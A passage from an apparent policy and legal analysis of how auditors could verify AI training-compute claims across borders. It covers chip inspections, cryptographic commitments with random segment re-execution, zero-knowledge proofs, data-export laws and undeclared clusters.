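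Because a large run uses many chips, inspectors need to examine only a few. Shavit calculates that for an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that went well beyond 1.3×10^26 operations. Catching a run of about 10^25 operations would take roughly 770. But many existing chips lack the necessary security features, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current and upcoming chips would withstand a determined state.

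The developer can instead make the fingerprints in ordinary software. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, built and tested a version of this method for scientific research. Applied to an offshore run, it would work as follows:

1. The developer divides the run into segments of equal length and saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model's state, at the start and end of each. It combines the fingerprints of the checkpoints, training data and job logs into one short value, the commitment, and sends it abroad or publishes it.
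2. After the developer has committed to the whole run, a public random number determines which segments the verifier will check. *OVIG* (2026) describes a similar draw that uses a number published only after the commitments.
3. The developer loads the chosen segments onto a trusted cluster in the host state. The cluster checks the files against the commitment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the recorded checkpoint.
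4. The verifier reports whether the segments passed and how many operations they represent. The model, data and logs stay in the host state.

The order of these steps matters. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if the verifier reveals its choices while training continues, a developer that has seen the last choice can safely falsify the rest of the run.

A commitment shows that nobody has changed a record since the developer committed to it, but the developer could have committed to invented logs. The verifier therefore also has to repeat some of the training.

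### How many segments to repeat

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier picks *k* at random, the chance that every pick is genuine is about (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore:

**detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^k**

| Share of segments that is false | 10 checks | 29 checks | 299 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 25% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
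| 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The number of checks does not depend on the size of the run. Suppose the developer divides a month of the example cluster's work, at 50% utilization, into 10,000 segments. Twenty-nine of them contain about 3.3×10^23 operations, which 1,000 chips of the same type could repeat in roughly three days. Storage is the larger burden. If each checkpoint took 10 terabytes, 10,000 of them would fill 100 petabytes. With 1,000 longer segments, the developer would need a tenth of the storage, but repeating 29 of them would take the verifier's chips a month.

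The formula roughly matched the results when Nguyen and colleagues repeated 10 segments from each partly fabricated run. When a tenth of a run was fabricated, the formula predicted that at most 35% of such runs would escape detection, and 31% to 49% did, depending on the type of model. When half was fabricated, none escaped. One fabricated run passed because the verifier drew only one affected segment, and the developer had really computed most of it. Verifiers have to tolerate small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time on a graphics chip, but the tolerance in that case was too generous.

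Their largest model had about 500,000 parameters, and a model with one trillion would be two million times larger. They also tested only simple forgeries. Earlier researchers had found ways to construct false training records that pass such checks and take fewer resources to produce than honest training. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries among the problems that still need research.

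### Training that the developer leaves out

These tests involved people who claimed training they had not done. A developer trying to stay below a legal threshold would instead leave out training it had done. In the example, it could delete 6,000 of the 10,000 segments from the middle of the run, which would cut the reported total from 1.1×10^26 to 4.5×10^25 operations. It could then join the remaining parts with one false segment. Only one of the 4,001 segments would be false, and 29 random checks would have a 0.7% chance of finding it.

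Before repeating a few segments, the verifier therefore needs to examine all of them with a method that takes less computation. It could measure how far the model's parameters moved in each segment, which requires no training. A segment that replaced 6,000 others should show an unusually large change. The developer could hide that change by spreading it over many segments, but random checks would then be more likely to find one of them.

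The segments must also form an unbroken chain to the released model. Nguyen and colleagues' design does not require this, but they note that the verifier could check it from the fingerprints alone. Shavit adds that the starting parameters should come from a known random-number generator. Otherwise a developer could present a half-trained model as a new one and report one long run as several short ones.

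Even a complete chain omits some work that counts toward the European threshold, such as generating synthetic training data. The auditor would have to find that work by accounting for the cluster's other chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the declared jobs with readings from power meters and other sensors, but they expect large margins of error.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

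A zero-knowledge proof could make the trusted cluster unnecessary. Such a proof is a file that lets anyone confirm that a computer did a stated calculation correctly, without seeing the private data it used. A developer could prove that a committed series of training steps produced its model and took fewer than 10^26 operations. The developer would create the proof in the host state, and an auditor abroad could check it without visiting the cluster or seeing the logs.

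Checking such a proof takes little computation, but creating one takes an enormous amount, because the computer has to translate the whole calculation into equations and account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) surveyed existing systems and tested several in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The systems they list for proving the training of large language models cover only fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, and only when it trains a small add-on called an adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes one such system. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) certify only how well the finished model performs, without proving the training. The table shows the times these papers report.

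| What the proof covers | Model size | Time to create it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full training step of an image model | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds | Kaizen, a 2024 system, cited by Liang and colleagues |
| One adapter fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | System surveyed by Xia and colleagues |
| One adapter fine-tuning step | Not given | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* |
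| Performance of a finished model on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

In Xia and colleagues' tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one fine-tuning step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself. At the lower ratio, the example cluster would need about 410 years to prove its 30-day run. Finishing the proof in a month would take 175 million chips. The real figures would probably be higher still, because *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* estimates that training only an adapter makes the proof about ten times smaller than training the whole model. Specialized hardware may speed up proving, but only three of the twenty designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed had been tried on neural networks, and those networks were all of a type used mainly for images.

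The performance proof is much closer to practical use. The developer commits to its model before the auditor chooses the test text, so it cannot tune the model to the test. Liang and colleagues estimated 131 seconds by adding separate timings for the parts of the calculation they covered, so the figure is not the time for a complete proof. A safety institute could use such a proof to check a claim about a model's abilities. The proof would not show how much computation went into the model, because developers can reach the same performance with very different amounts.

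### What could be used now

For the next few years, an auditor would have to rely on repeating segments of the run, but that method is not ready either. Scher and Thiergart call the necessary trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and expect most technical verification methods to need years of development. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Both papers assume that a government is trying to cheat, so a less reliable method might be good enough for an ordinary commercial audit.

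Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews easier to start soon. A large training run involves many people, who would have to keep their accounts consistent. But an engineer who describes a run to a foreign official may break the same laws as one who sends the logs. Article 1 bis of France's Law 68-678, for example, covers spoken disclosures. Interviews, like inspections, would therefore need the host state's permission.

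### Whether a fingerprint or a proof counts as data

Suppose a developer trains a model in Guizhou and sends the European Commission's AI Office a fingerprint of its logs every hour. Each fingerprint is only a few dozen characters long, but it is an electronic record, so it counts as data under China's Data Security Law. Read literally, Article 36 requires approval to send the fingerprint to a foreign law-enforcement body, just as it does for the full log.

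The developer could reasonably reply that a fingerprint reveals nothing about the run until someone produces the file behind it. That argument does not work for a zero-knowledge proof or a verifier's verdict, because each is meant to convey information about the run, such as that it used fewer than 10^26 operations. No Chinese court or regulator is publicly known to have ruled on either question.

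The developer might avoid part of the problem by publishing its fingerprints during training. Article 36 concerns disclosure to foreign authorities, and a notice on a public website does not clearly count as that. The argument is weaker if the developer publishes the fingerprints mainly for the AI Office, since Zhou and colleagues expect companies to need approval when they foresee that an authority will receive the data. The developer would still need approval to send the final verdict, but it could no longer change its records unnoticed while it waited, so a slow approval would do less damage to the evidence.

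The table compares the main grounds for refusal.

| Ground for refusal | Raw job logs | Fingerprint | Verdict or proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, important data or state secrets | Can apply | Very unlikely to apply | Applies only if the compute figure itself is sensitive |
| China's Article 36 | Approval needed | Approval needed on a literal reading | Approval probably needed |
| A Decree 835 finding against the audit | Forbidden | Forbidden if it assists the audit | Forbidden |
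| France's Article 1 bis | Treaty channel needed for foreign proceedings | Same rule if it counts as technical information | Treaty channel needed for foreign proceedings |
| Switzerland's Article 271 | Permit needed for official evidence-gathering | Permit may be needed if made for a foreign authority | Permit probably needed to repeat segments there |

Cryptography therefore weakens an objection based on secrecy but does not remove a ban that depends on who receives the evidence. It could still help in a dispute, because a host state that refuses to release even a yes-or-no answer would find it hard to argue that it is protecting floor plans or customer names. An American judge might then give the state's interest less weight in the comity analysis. In Europe, the judge in the Nuctech case noted that the company had not suggested another lawful way to provide the information. A developer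 could avoid that criticism by offering to have segments of the run repeated in China, provided it had asked for Chinese approval.

Shavit argues that a refusal to cooperate would be a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. That inference is much weaker when the law forbids cooperation, because an honest operator would have to refuse too.

### Clusters that nobody declared

All these methods depend on someone declaring the cluster and the run. If a developer trained a second model on chips rented by another company, the records of the declared run could still pass every test. The engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia could have done their training without making any commitments, and auditors would not have known that the run existed.

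Baker and colleagues treat hidden clusters as a separate problem. They suggest tracking chips from the factory until their destruction, and relying on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, since a developer can spread a run over many small sites. Shavit proposes an international register of chip owners, which he thinks is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023. Inspectors would check random chips against the register, much as in an end-use check.

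A register could cover new chips fairly well, but many older ones are already in use and governments may not be able to locate them. A register can therefore rule out only hidden runs that are too large for the untracked chips to perform. At 50% utilization, about 6,300 untracked H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations of 16-bit training in a year.
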